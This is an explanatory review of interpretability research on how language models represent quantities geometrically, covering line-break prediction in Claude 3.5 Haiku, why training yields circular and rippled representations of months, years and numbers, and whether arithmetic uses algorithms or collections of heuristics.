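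## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break the line

A line of 42 characters is nearly full in a document that wraps at 50 characters but about half full in one that wraps at 80. Haiku must therefore compare its character count with the line width, and then the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads make the first comparison by rotating one curve against another. The second comparison needs little more than a weighted sum.

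### The line width is stored at the newline

Haiku represents the width of a finished line at the newline token that ends it. There, a family of dictionary features responds to the number of characters since the previous newline, each feature covering a range of widths. The model seems to measure this width much as it keeps the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. This may be because the counting heads attend by default to the last newline, a method that needs adjusting when the current token is itself a newline.

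In the "aluminum" prompt, the count of 42 is at the word "called" and the width is at an earlier newline, so only attention can combine them. The attribution graph directly connected the previous newline to features that predict a new one. The researchers then looked at which features made a head attend to that newline. The most important feature at the current token responded to counts of 35 to 50, and the most important at the newline responded to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. They called this kind of head a boundary head because it responds when the line is close to its limit.

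### Rotating one curve against another

A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. To see how a boundary head treats character count and line width, the researchers trained a probe for each of 150 line widths, as they had for each character count. They then multiplied the count probes' directions by the head's query matrix and the width probes' directions by its key matrix.

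Before this step, each count's direction in the residual stream is most similar to that of the equal width, but their cosine similarity is never higher than about 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. After the head applies its matrices, the best-matching directions are almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Each count now best matches a width slightly larger than itself, and the head attends most to the newline when the line is a few characters short of its limit. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

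A circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose that each character takes up an angle $w$, so that a count of $i$ is at the angle $wi$ and a width of $k$ is at $wk$. The query matrix rotates the count forward by a fixed offset of $e$ characters, and the key matrix leaves the width where it is:

$$\text{query}=\big(\cos w(i+e),\ \sin w(i+e)\big),\qquad \text{key}=\big(\cos wk,\ \sin wk\big)$$

Their inner product is

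$$\cos w(i+e)\cos wk+\sin w(i+e)\sin wk=\cos\big(w(k-i-e)\big)$$

This is largest when $k-i=e$, meaning exactly $e$ characters are left. With an offset of 5, the match peaks at a count of 45 in a document that wraps at 50, and at 75 in one that wraps at 80. The same two matrices therefore work for every line width.

A single circle gives a very broad peak. Haiku's count lies on a curve in six dimensions, which is enough for three circles, and a matrix can rotate each circle by its own angle. The next table compares one circle of period 150 with the average of three circles of periods 150, 75 and 50, again with an offset of 5. The numbers are illustrative, not measured from Haiku.

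| Characters left | Match on one circle | Match on three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| 15 | 0.914 | 0.631 |
| 20 | 0.809 | 0.270 |
| 35 | 0.309 | −0.436 |
| 60 | −0.669 | 0.012 |

On three circles, the match falls much faster near the peak, but it rises again after 35. Haiku's real curves have similar secondary peaks. The researchers say these do little harm because the step that turns scores into attention weights exaggerates the differences between scores.

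Most curves that bend this sharply would not allow such a rotation, because no single matrix would move every point forward by the same number of characters. A curve built from circles has such a matrix, and Haiku's curve is close to that form. Sine and cosine waves captured at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible.

### The same comparison on a straight line

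If the count $i$ and the width $k$ each lay on a straight line, the head's matrices could only stretch or shift them. Without a shift, the inner product would be proportional to $i\times k$, which doesn't measure how much room is left on the line. At a count of 45 in a document that wraps at 50, the product is 2,250 and 5 characters are left. At a count of 30 in a document that wraps at 80, the product is higher, at 2,400, even though 50 characters are left. For any one width, the product grows steadily with the count and doesn't change distinctively when the line is nearly full.

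A head could do somewhat better if it also had a constant. A query of $(-i, 1)$ and a key of $(1, k)$ would then give $k-i$, the number of characters left. But this score also changes steadily, so it can't peak at a chosen distance. The scores of competing tokens might still supply a threshold, so the comparison may be possible without a curve, though a curve makes it much easier.

### Several heads with different offsets

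The drawback of a peak is that the match is the same at equal distances on either side of it. One of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are. If the next word needs 10 characters, Haiku should break the line in the first case and continue it in the second.

On a single circle of period 150, a head with an offset of 11 scores 0.969 whether 5 or 17 characters are left. A second head with an offset of 17 can distinguish the two cases, because it scores 0.876 at 5 and 1 at 17.

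Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, and the heads within a set have different offsets. The researchers measured how the output of three of them changed with the number of characters left:

| Head | Where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters left |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. As with the character count, it takes several heads to produce the bend. For this reason, after finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that there would be others, and they found them. That makes the geometric account more convincing than if they had only fitted it to heads they already knew.

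They also repeated their ablation and replacement experiments in this two-dimensional space. As before, ablating it harmed Haiku's predictions mainly when the next token was a newline. Changing the represented number of characters left in the "aluminum" prompt changed the probability of a newline, as expected if later layers read the remaining space from these two dimensions.

### Comparing the space left with the next word

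About a third of the way through the network, Haiku has features for how close the line is to its limit. They respond the same way whatever the next word is. Later features combine this information with the word the model is about to predict. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature was one of these later features, which the researchers call a break predictor. Its two main inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for being near the limit. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

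Haiku also has break suppressors, which make a newline less likely when the next token only just fits. Some features of both kinds also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This makes sense because the model may be wrong about the next word, and the actual word must still fit on the line.

To find the geometry behind these features, the researchers took activations from about 90 per cent of the way through the network. They averaged the activations for each number of characters left and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately. A flatter shape may be enough here because these numbers are much smaller than the character count, which can reach 150.

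In a simplified version, the model stores the remaining space $r$ along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and the length $\ell$ of the next word along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$, both of length 1. The residual stream then contains

$$r\,\mathbf{u}+\ell\,\mathbf{v}$$

and its inner product with $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}$ is $\ell-r$. The line should break when this is greater than zero. On a graph of $r$ against $\ell$, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, and in more dimensions a flat plane does the same job.

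If both numbers were stored along the same direction, the stream would contain only their total. Eight characters left and a ten-character word would look the same as ten characters left and an eight-character word, although only the second word fits. Any two distinct directions would avoid this in principle, but if they are perpendicular, an error in one number doesn't affect the other.

This step can use a weighted sum because both numbers are now at the same token. The count and the line width were at different tokens, so an attention head compared them by multiplying.

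In the "aluminum" prompt, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so 8 are left. The word "aluminum" needs 10, counting its space and full stop. Since $10-8=2$ is greater than zero, Haiku should break the line. In the other version of the prompt, "tin" needs only 5, and $5-8=-3$, so the word stays on the line.

The paper gives the condition for a break as $i-j\geq0$, where $i$ is the number of characters left and $j$ is the length of the next token. As written, this would break the line whenever the next token fits. The paper's appendix has the correct direction, with the break predictors active only when the next token is longer than the space left.

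### How well the plane predicts real line breaks

The researchers had fitted the plane to averages, and they next tested it on individual tokens in real data. It predicted whether a newline should come next with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen position where the line should break scores higher than a randomly chosen position where it shouldn't, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Some errors arise because the plane uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku doesn't always know which word comes next.

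This result shows that the information is easy to read from the activations. It is weaker evidence than the researchers have for the count and the remaining space, because they didn't report moving activations across the plane to see whether Haiku changed its decision. The break predictor in the attribution graph does suggest that the model combines the same two quantities.

The method depends on the model having one likely next word. If Haiku gave "aluminum" a probability of 60 per cent and "tin" 40 per cent, and only "tin" fit on the line, an ideal mechanism would move the 60 per cent to the newline and leave "tin" at 40. The researchers checked for this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to redistribute probability word by word.

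The room left at the end of a line can help Haiku predict the first word of the next one. If a line ends with eight characters to spare, the next word and the space before it must need at least nine, or the word would have fitted. Haiku has a family of features that represent how much room was left on the line that has just ended.

### Disrupting the count with two characters

To see what else the counting heads do, the researchers examined them on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended instead to the characters @@, which appear in git diffs (lists of the changes between two versions of a file). A line in a diff may start with line numbers between two @@ markers, followed by code, so it can make sense to count from the marker instead of the newline.

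When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to both the @@ and the previous newline, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted a line break. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places, half of them the same character twice. Without any insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs changed it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction, and it made no clear difference whether the two characters were the same. A few pairs, including @@, >>, }} and ||, disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these were related to code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to change the prediction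 more.

That correlation supports the researchers' account of the heads, but other explanations are possible. A pair such as }} might make the passage look like code, which could change the model's predictions in other ways. The published attention patterns also come from newline tokens, where Haiku measures the widths of earlier lines, so the illusion may distort its estimate of the line width as well as its character count.

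The researchers also tested this more directly by asking Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting @@ into one of them could change Haiku's answer, as if it were counting only the characters after the marker. When the part after the marker was still longer than the other text, Haiku correctly chose the other text as shorter. The order of the options made no difference.

### What the account leaves out

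Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. The two full lines in the "aluminum" prompt have 49 and 47 characters, and the limit is 50. If the model relied on the second line alone, it would calculate that 5 characters were left instead of 8 and would break the line before some words that fit. The longest line so far would give a better estimate, and the researchers suggest that the model may use either that or an average weighted toward recent lines.

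Words made of several tokens are another problem. The researchers measured the length of the next token, but the first token of a long word may fit on a line that is too short for the whole word. They think the model must have another mechanism for these cases, but they couldn't see it. They also didn't study how Haiku deals with uncertainty in its count, with documents whose line width changes, or with special cases such as links, where some characters may not count towards the width.

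### Similar comparisons in other models

A model can also rotate a query by a fixed offset to find a token at a fixed distance. Many transformers use rotary positional encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes how a head can use these encodings to attend to the previous token. If the head's queries are a suitably rotated version of its keys, each query lines up exactly with the key one position back. Designers build the rotation by position into these transformers, whereas Haiku had to learn during training both the curve for the character count and the rotation that compares it with the width.

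In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar operations in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables and the sizes of numbers. For each attention head, they measured the distances between the average vectors for different values before and after applying the query matrix. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances.

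| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table rows | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Size of numbers | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

These are the highest scores of any head. In Qwen, the heads with high scores for indentation kept the levels in order, while those with high scores for number size mostly did not. Bassi and Tomar conclude that such operations depend on both the task and the model.

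Their score measures something slightly different from the rotation in Haiku. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated its input would have a twist score of zero. A boundary head also has to line up two different quantities, whereas each of these tests followed one quantity through the query matrix. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma and Qwen have boundary heads for line breaks.

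### Features and curves as two descriptions

The whole mechanism can be described in terms of dictionary features, without mentioning curves. In that description, a boundary head strongly connects the feature for counts of 35 to 50 with the feature for lines of 40 to 60 characters, and connects other pairs in a similar way. In the geometric description, the head rotates the count curve by a few characters. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as two descriptions of the same object. A position on the curve determines which features are active and how strongly, and their activity determines the position, apart from what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

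The geometric description is much shorter than the feature description because it replaces a long list of connections with one rotation and an offset. It also explains why the connections follow a regular pattern. The researchers call the unnecessary detail in the feature description a "complexity tax".

The researchers needed the features to find the curves, because their early probes had failed and they hadn't expected Haiku to store the line width only at newlines. It also helped that a character count is easy to calculate for any text. For parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as working out that element 13 is aluminum, they had no such number to plot and relied on the features alone.

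## Why training produces circles and rippled curves

Language models learn to represent months and character counts on curves, although nobody designed them to and training only rewards them for predicting the next token. Researchers have two main explanations for these shapes, and both rest on the same mathematics. One is that a model has limited space for representing values, and a curve that bends through a few dimensions fits many of them efficiently. The other is that months, years and numbers already have this structure in the statistics of text, and the model learns it from there.

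### From similarities to waves

Suppose that the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year. For example, it could be 1 between a month and itself and halve with each month of distance. January then has a similarity of 0.5 to February and December, 0.25 to March and November, and about 0.016 to July. The similarities between all pairs of months fill a table with twelve rows and twelve columns.

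Now suppose that a model gives each month a vector, and that the inner products of these vectors match the table. An eigenvector of the table is a list of twelve numbers, one for each month, that changes only by a scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, when we multiply it by the table. Each eigenvector gives the months' relative positions along one direction, and a larger eigenvalue means that the months are more spread out along it.

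For a table like this one, the eigenvectors are waves. Take a cosine wave that completes $k$ cycles in a year, and write $s(m)$ for the similarity of two months that are $m$ places apart. Multiplying the wave by the table gives, for month $i$,

$$\sum_m s(m)\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(i+m)}{12}=\cos\tfrac{2\pi ki}{12}\sum_m s(m)\cos\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}-\sin\tfrac{2\pi ki}{12}\sum_m s(m)\sin\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}$$

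where $m$ runs from −5 to 6. The last sum is zero, because the similarity is the same $m$ months ahead and $m$ months back, while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k=\sum_m s(m)\cos\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}$$

A sine wave with the same number of cycles gives the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. Each pair places the months on a circle.

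| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Arrangement of the months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | All at the same point |
| 1 | 1.98 (twice) | Circle in calendar order |
| 2 | 0.98 (twice) | Circle that repeats every six months |
| 3 | 0.61 (twice) | Circle that repeats every four months |
| 4 | 0.42 (twice) | Circle that repeats every three months |
| 5 | 0.36 (twice) | Circle with steps of five twelfths of a turn |
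| 6 | 0.33 | Two points, for odd and even months |

PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the wave with no cycles. The first two principal components then show the months in a circle. The faster waves are smaller and bend this circle up and down in further dimensions. Researchers call these bends ripples. The calculation doesn't rely on any facts about language models, and it helps explain why PCA readily produces waves from smoothly varying data, the risk that Dyer and Kording discuss.

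### Many points in a few dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how small networks arrange more features than they have dimensions. When the features were independent, equally important and equally rare, they spread out like electric charges repelling each other on a sphere. Correlated features sometimes merged instead, which hinted at something closer to principal component analysis (PCA), but there was no full theory of such cases. Character counts are far from independent, because it is useful for the representation of 42 to resemble those of 41 and 43.

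Gurnee and colleagues built a toy model of this case. They started with 150 points on a circle, each represented by a vector that should be similar to its neighbours' vectors and at right angles to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions. They then kept only the similarity matrix's five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For this pattern, those are a constant vector and the two slowest pairs of sine and cosine waves.

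A simplified version shows the effect. If the five waves have equal weight, two points separated by an angle $\theta$ have a similarity of $(1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta)/5$. Suppose also that a point should resemble only the points fewer than 15 places away:

| Places apart | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
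| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls, turns negative and rises again, a pattern engineers call ringing. A sharp peak needs many waves that add up at one place and cancel everywhere else. Without the fast waves, the rest don't fully cancel.

Haiku's representations of character counts show the same pattern. Nearby counts have similar representations, counts further apart have negative similarity, and counts further apart still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues found this in the average activations for each count, in their probe directions and in the dictionary features.

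The researchers also ran a simulation without eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and connected them in a loop. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities again showed ringing. The curve bent more with more dimensions or a narrower range of attraction. In three dimensions it looked like the seam of a baseball.

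So ripples can develop gradually under simple pressures, as they would have to during training. But the simulation and the toy model both assume that neighbours should be similar. This is reasonable for character counts, because the model needs nearby counts to have similar effects. For months and years, the similarity could come from text.

### Circles from word statistics alone

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested this with word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the relevant table has the entries

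$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.4 if they appear together 50 per cent more often than that. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that training a common kind of word embedding approximately finds the eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues.

Karkada and colleagues also assumed that the entry for a pair of months depends only on the time between them. Under this assumption, the months' part of the table has the form in the example above, and the embeddings must lie on a loop built from sines and cosines. In Wikipedia, the association between months did depend mainly on the interval and faded roughly exponentially as it grew.

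Years don't form a cycle, so the derivation needs changes at the two ends of the range. The researchers proved that the solutions are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range, and they form an open curve. The size of wave $n$ is

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is its frequency and $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. Faster waves are smaller, so a flat plot shows an open loop, and the ripples appear only when we add a third dimension.

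To test these predictions, the researchers trained embeddings for 25,000 words on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled curve, as predicted. "May" was out of place, though, because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they chose the axes of the plot. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars because so many articles are about them.

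They found similar shapes in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. "May" was no longer a problem there, because the prompt made clear that it meant the month. They also studied the 48 contiguous US states in this model and in EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole passages into vectors. The states' values along the main directions changed gradually across the map. In Gemma 2 2B, they had to skip the first direction because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

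The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a number from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from the waves, and more waves give a better approximation. In the embeddings for 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate as the researchers gave the probe more components. This may help explain why a linear probe could read Haiku's curved character count so well.

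The researchers also erased the months' associations with each other by setting those entries of the table to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, because other words supplied the missing information. The season affects a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The circle still appeared when the researchers reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

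The number of dimensions also matters. According to the simplified theory, an embedding with one dimension for each of the 25,000 words would reproduce the zeros exactly and lose the circle. An embedding with only 1,000 dimensions keeps the broad patterns that many words share, including the seasonal one.

Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, not for transformers such as Gemma, where the evidence is mainly that the measured shapes resemble the predicted ones. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the table built from Wikipedia has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory usually gets the absolute sizes of the waves wrong, though their relative sizes and frequencies fit well. The theory is also harder to apply to character counts. No word stands for "42 characters into the line", so Haiku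 can't learn that curve directly from word pairs.

### Distances along the curve

If similarity in text shapes these curves, distances along them might match distances in the concept. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out when they do. The paper treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. Its main condition is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their representations is a function $g(d^2)$ that depends only on the distance $d$ and falls as $d$ grows.

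For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is two minus twice the cosine similarity. When $d$ is small, the similarity is about $1+g'(0)\,d^2$, where $g'(0)$ is negative. The distance between the two vectors is therefore about

$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

so every short step along the concept produces a proportional step along the curve. Adding up the steps extends this to the whole curve. The result holds only for distances along the curve. Straight-line distances can mislead, since ringing can make two distant values more similar than two that are closer together.

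Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, the route lengths were nearly proportional to the number of days between dates, counted around the year, with a correlation of 0.97. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weaker.

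The years were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced. The distances between them fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers placed each year at $\log(2019-\text{year})$, using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers tried the logarithm only after even spacing had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Still, the uneven spacing shows that GPT-2's years don't fully meet Karkada and colleagues' assumption that only the interval between two years matters.

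Modell and colleagues also suggest why a model might benefit from extra bends in the curve. If later layers use only a value $z$, a simple arc is enough, because a weighted sum can recover $z$ from it. If they also use quantities such as $z^2$ and $z^3$, the curve has to extend into more dimensions. Some shapes would therefore be useful for computation whether or not they already exist in the statistics of text.

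### Circles from data and circles for a task

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, varied the number of available dimensions and the data separately. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into $m$ numbers and then rebuild the list. One experiment used twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. With $m$ below 6, the features lay on a circle. With $m$ between 6 and 10, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and a ReLU removed the resulting errors. With $m = 12$, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and there was no circle. In this experiment, correlated data did not produce a circle unless dimensions were also scarce.

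The researchers repeated this with real text, recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. A network with 1,000 dimensions again placed the months in a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". The overlap between these two words is useful because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out. A network can therefore benefit from overlap when features are correlated, which may answer Apollo Research's objection that superposition alone doesn't explain the calendar order.

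Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, has an effect similar to limited room. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while keeping only the 1,000 main directions of the data requires about 1,000. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in small networks and weaker ones in larger networks, but weight decay strengthened them again. Many language models are trained with weight decay, so they may keep such shapes even where they have room for separate directions.

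Correlations can't explain every circle. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so nothing in the data places 5 closer to 6 than to 50. Nanda and colleagues' network still put the numbers on circles. Prieto and colleagues reproduced this and added a second task, in which a network had to give the direction from one US city to another. It learned a map of the cities, although no pair of cities appeared together more often than any other pair. In both tasks, calculating the answer requires the coordinates.

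To check this, the researchers removed either the directions that contain the coordinates or everything else in the embeddings:

| Directions kept | Modular addition | City directions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the coordinates | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except the coordinates | 3.1% | 22.4% |

A circle that comes from correlations can look just like one that a network learned for a task. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the arrangement of items on the circle matches how often they appear together. This check works in their experiments, but months are both correlated in text and useful for calculations, so a match for a language model's circle of months wouldn't rule out either origin.

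### Number codes with and without readable remainders

*Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model tested and in classical word embeddings. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. GPT-2 XL also learned its periodic code from ordinary text, before any training on addition. But a peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can find a number's last digit from its embedding.

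The researchers show this by placing the numbers from 0 to 999 on a line according to

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. They set $A$ to 5 and compared a small value of $B$ with a large one:

| Number | Position with $B=0.03$ | Position with $B=31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 27 | 35.06 | 97 |
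| 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 21 | 5.06 | 67 |

With the small $B$, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and no other numbers do, so a classifier only has to divide the line into ten sections. With the large $B$, the numbers that lie between 17 and 27 on the line include one with each of the other nine last digits, so the best linear classifier is right only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Yet the peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, because its height depends on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, not on how widely the numbers are scattered around them.

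This happens in trained networks as well. The researchers trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested how well a linear classifier could identify last digits. They used a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and they compared two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training:

| Network | Score with Muon | Score with AdamW |
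|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the older LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running state. The LSTM had a higher peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its last digits were unreadable. Its score rose to 39 when the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output, as in a transformer.

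They also changed the text while keeping the transformer and optimiser the same:

| Change to the training text | Score for last digits |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers moved to unrelated text | 28.8 |
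| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The peaks remained after all these changes. Whether the last digits were readable depended on several sources of information, including the words around a number and other nearby numbers.

When the researchers trained transformers only on addition, whether remainders became readable depended on the tokenizer. For six-digit sums, remainders for 2, 5 and 10 were readable when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token. With groups of three digits, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, so the network has to learn remainders. With a single token, it can add in other ways. The number system also matters, as training on sums written in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

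Eight large pretrained models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, passed the test easily, all scoring above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 84.4 for remainders after division by 7, which can't be determined from a number's last digit alone.

Number representations from which remainders can be read may help a model with arithmetic. A transformer trained on ordinary text later learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement destroys almost everything a model could learn about numbers from their context, including their relative size, so the remainders may not explain the faster learning.

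### What would show that a model uses a shape

Word embeddings arrange the months in a circle even though their training doesn't require calculating with months, so finding the same circle in a language model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Being able to read a number's remainder from the model's representations is stronger evidence than a peak in their Fourier spectrum, but it only shows that later layers could use the remainder.

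To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and predict what the model will do, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced one character count with another. They also have to intervene at the right place in the network. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but doesn't do addition on that circle, and researchers could see this only by experimenting at the layer where the model combines the month with the offset.

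## Algorithms or collections of heuristics

Interventions can show that a model uses a circle, but not how regular the computation around the circle is. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded from their work on GPT-J that language models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text. A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J and other models and found no such algorithm. In their view, a model answers a sum with a "bag of heuristics", adding up the effects of many rules that each apply to only some problems.

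### Sorting neurons by rule

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning them. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division rounded down.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" describes Llama 3 8B in most detail. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. For each operation, the model needed only about 200 neurons in each of those layers (1.5 per cent of the layer), or about 3,200 in total, to answer correctly when the rest were fixed at their average values.

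The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, much as Ameisen and colleagues later did for the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sorted the patterns into five kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | In subtraction, the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | In subtraction, the answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | In addition, the answer has a 6 in the tens place |
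| Identical numbers | In subtraction, both numbers are the same, so the answer is 0 |
| Several results | In division, the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Range, remainder and digit rules can also apply to one of the inputs. Neurons whose rules apply to a single input often don't promote any sensible answer themselves, and the researchers think these neurons supply information to later layers.

An automatic test matched neurons to rules. If $k$ problems satisfy a rule, the test finds the $k$ problems on which the neuron is most active and calculates the share of them that satisfy the rule. For rules about the answer, it also factors in how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. A neuron counts as following a rule if the share is at least 0.6, and it can follow several rules. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

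That figure is less impressive for broad rules than for narrow ones. A neuron that ignored a rule would still score about as high as the share of problems where the rule holds, which is 0.5 for an even first number but only 0.1 for a rule that holds in a tenth of problems. The researchers also had many candidate rules to match to neurons, and they had written those rules after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a model.

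### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on the problems that satisfied the rule, and by less on the others. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to overlap between rules, since other neurons still promote the right answer.

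In a second experiment, they worked out which rules should apply to a given problem's numbers and answer. In all four models, removing neurons that implement those rules reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number that implement other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

The experiments show that the neurons matter on the problems where their rules predict they should, but provide less evidence about how the neurons work together. The researchers had labelled each neuron by the problems on which it is most active, and setting a neuron to zero can only have a large effect where it was active. The experiments would therefore give much the same result if the same neurons formed an orderly algorithm.

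The theory also had trouble explaining the model's mistakes. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had first suspected that it fails when too few rules apply. They also found that the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems. But this is almost the same as saying that the model got those problems wrong, and we can't use it to predict which problems the model will fail.

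Pythia's training history is better evidence for the theory. The rules accumulated gradually across the model's public intermediate versions. On average, 79 per cent of the rules' contribution at each stage came from neurons that still followed the same rules at the end of training. Pythia showed no sign of a sudden switch to another method like the one in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Nikankin and colleagues say on their project page that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely.

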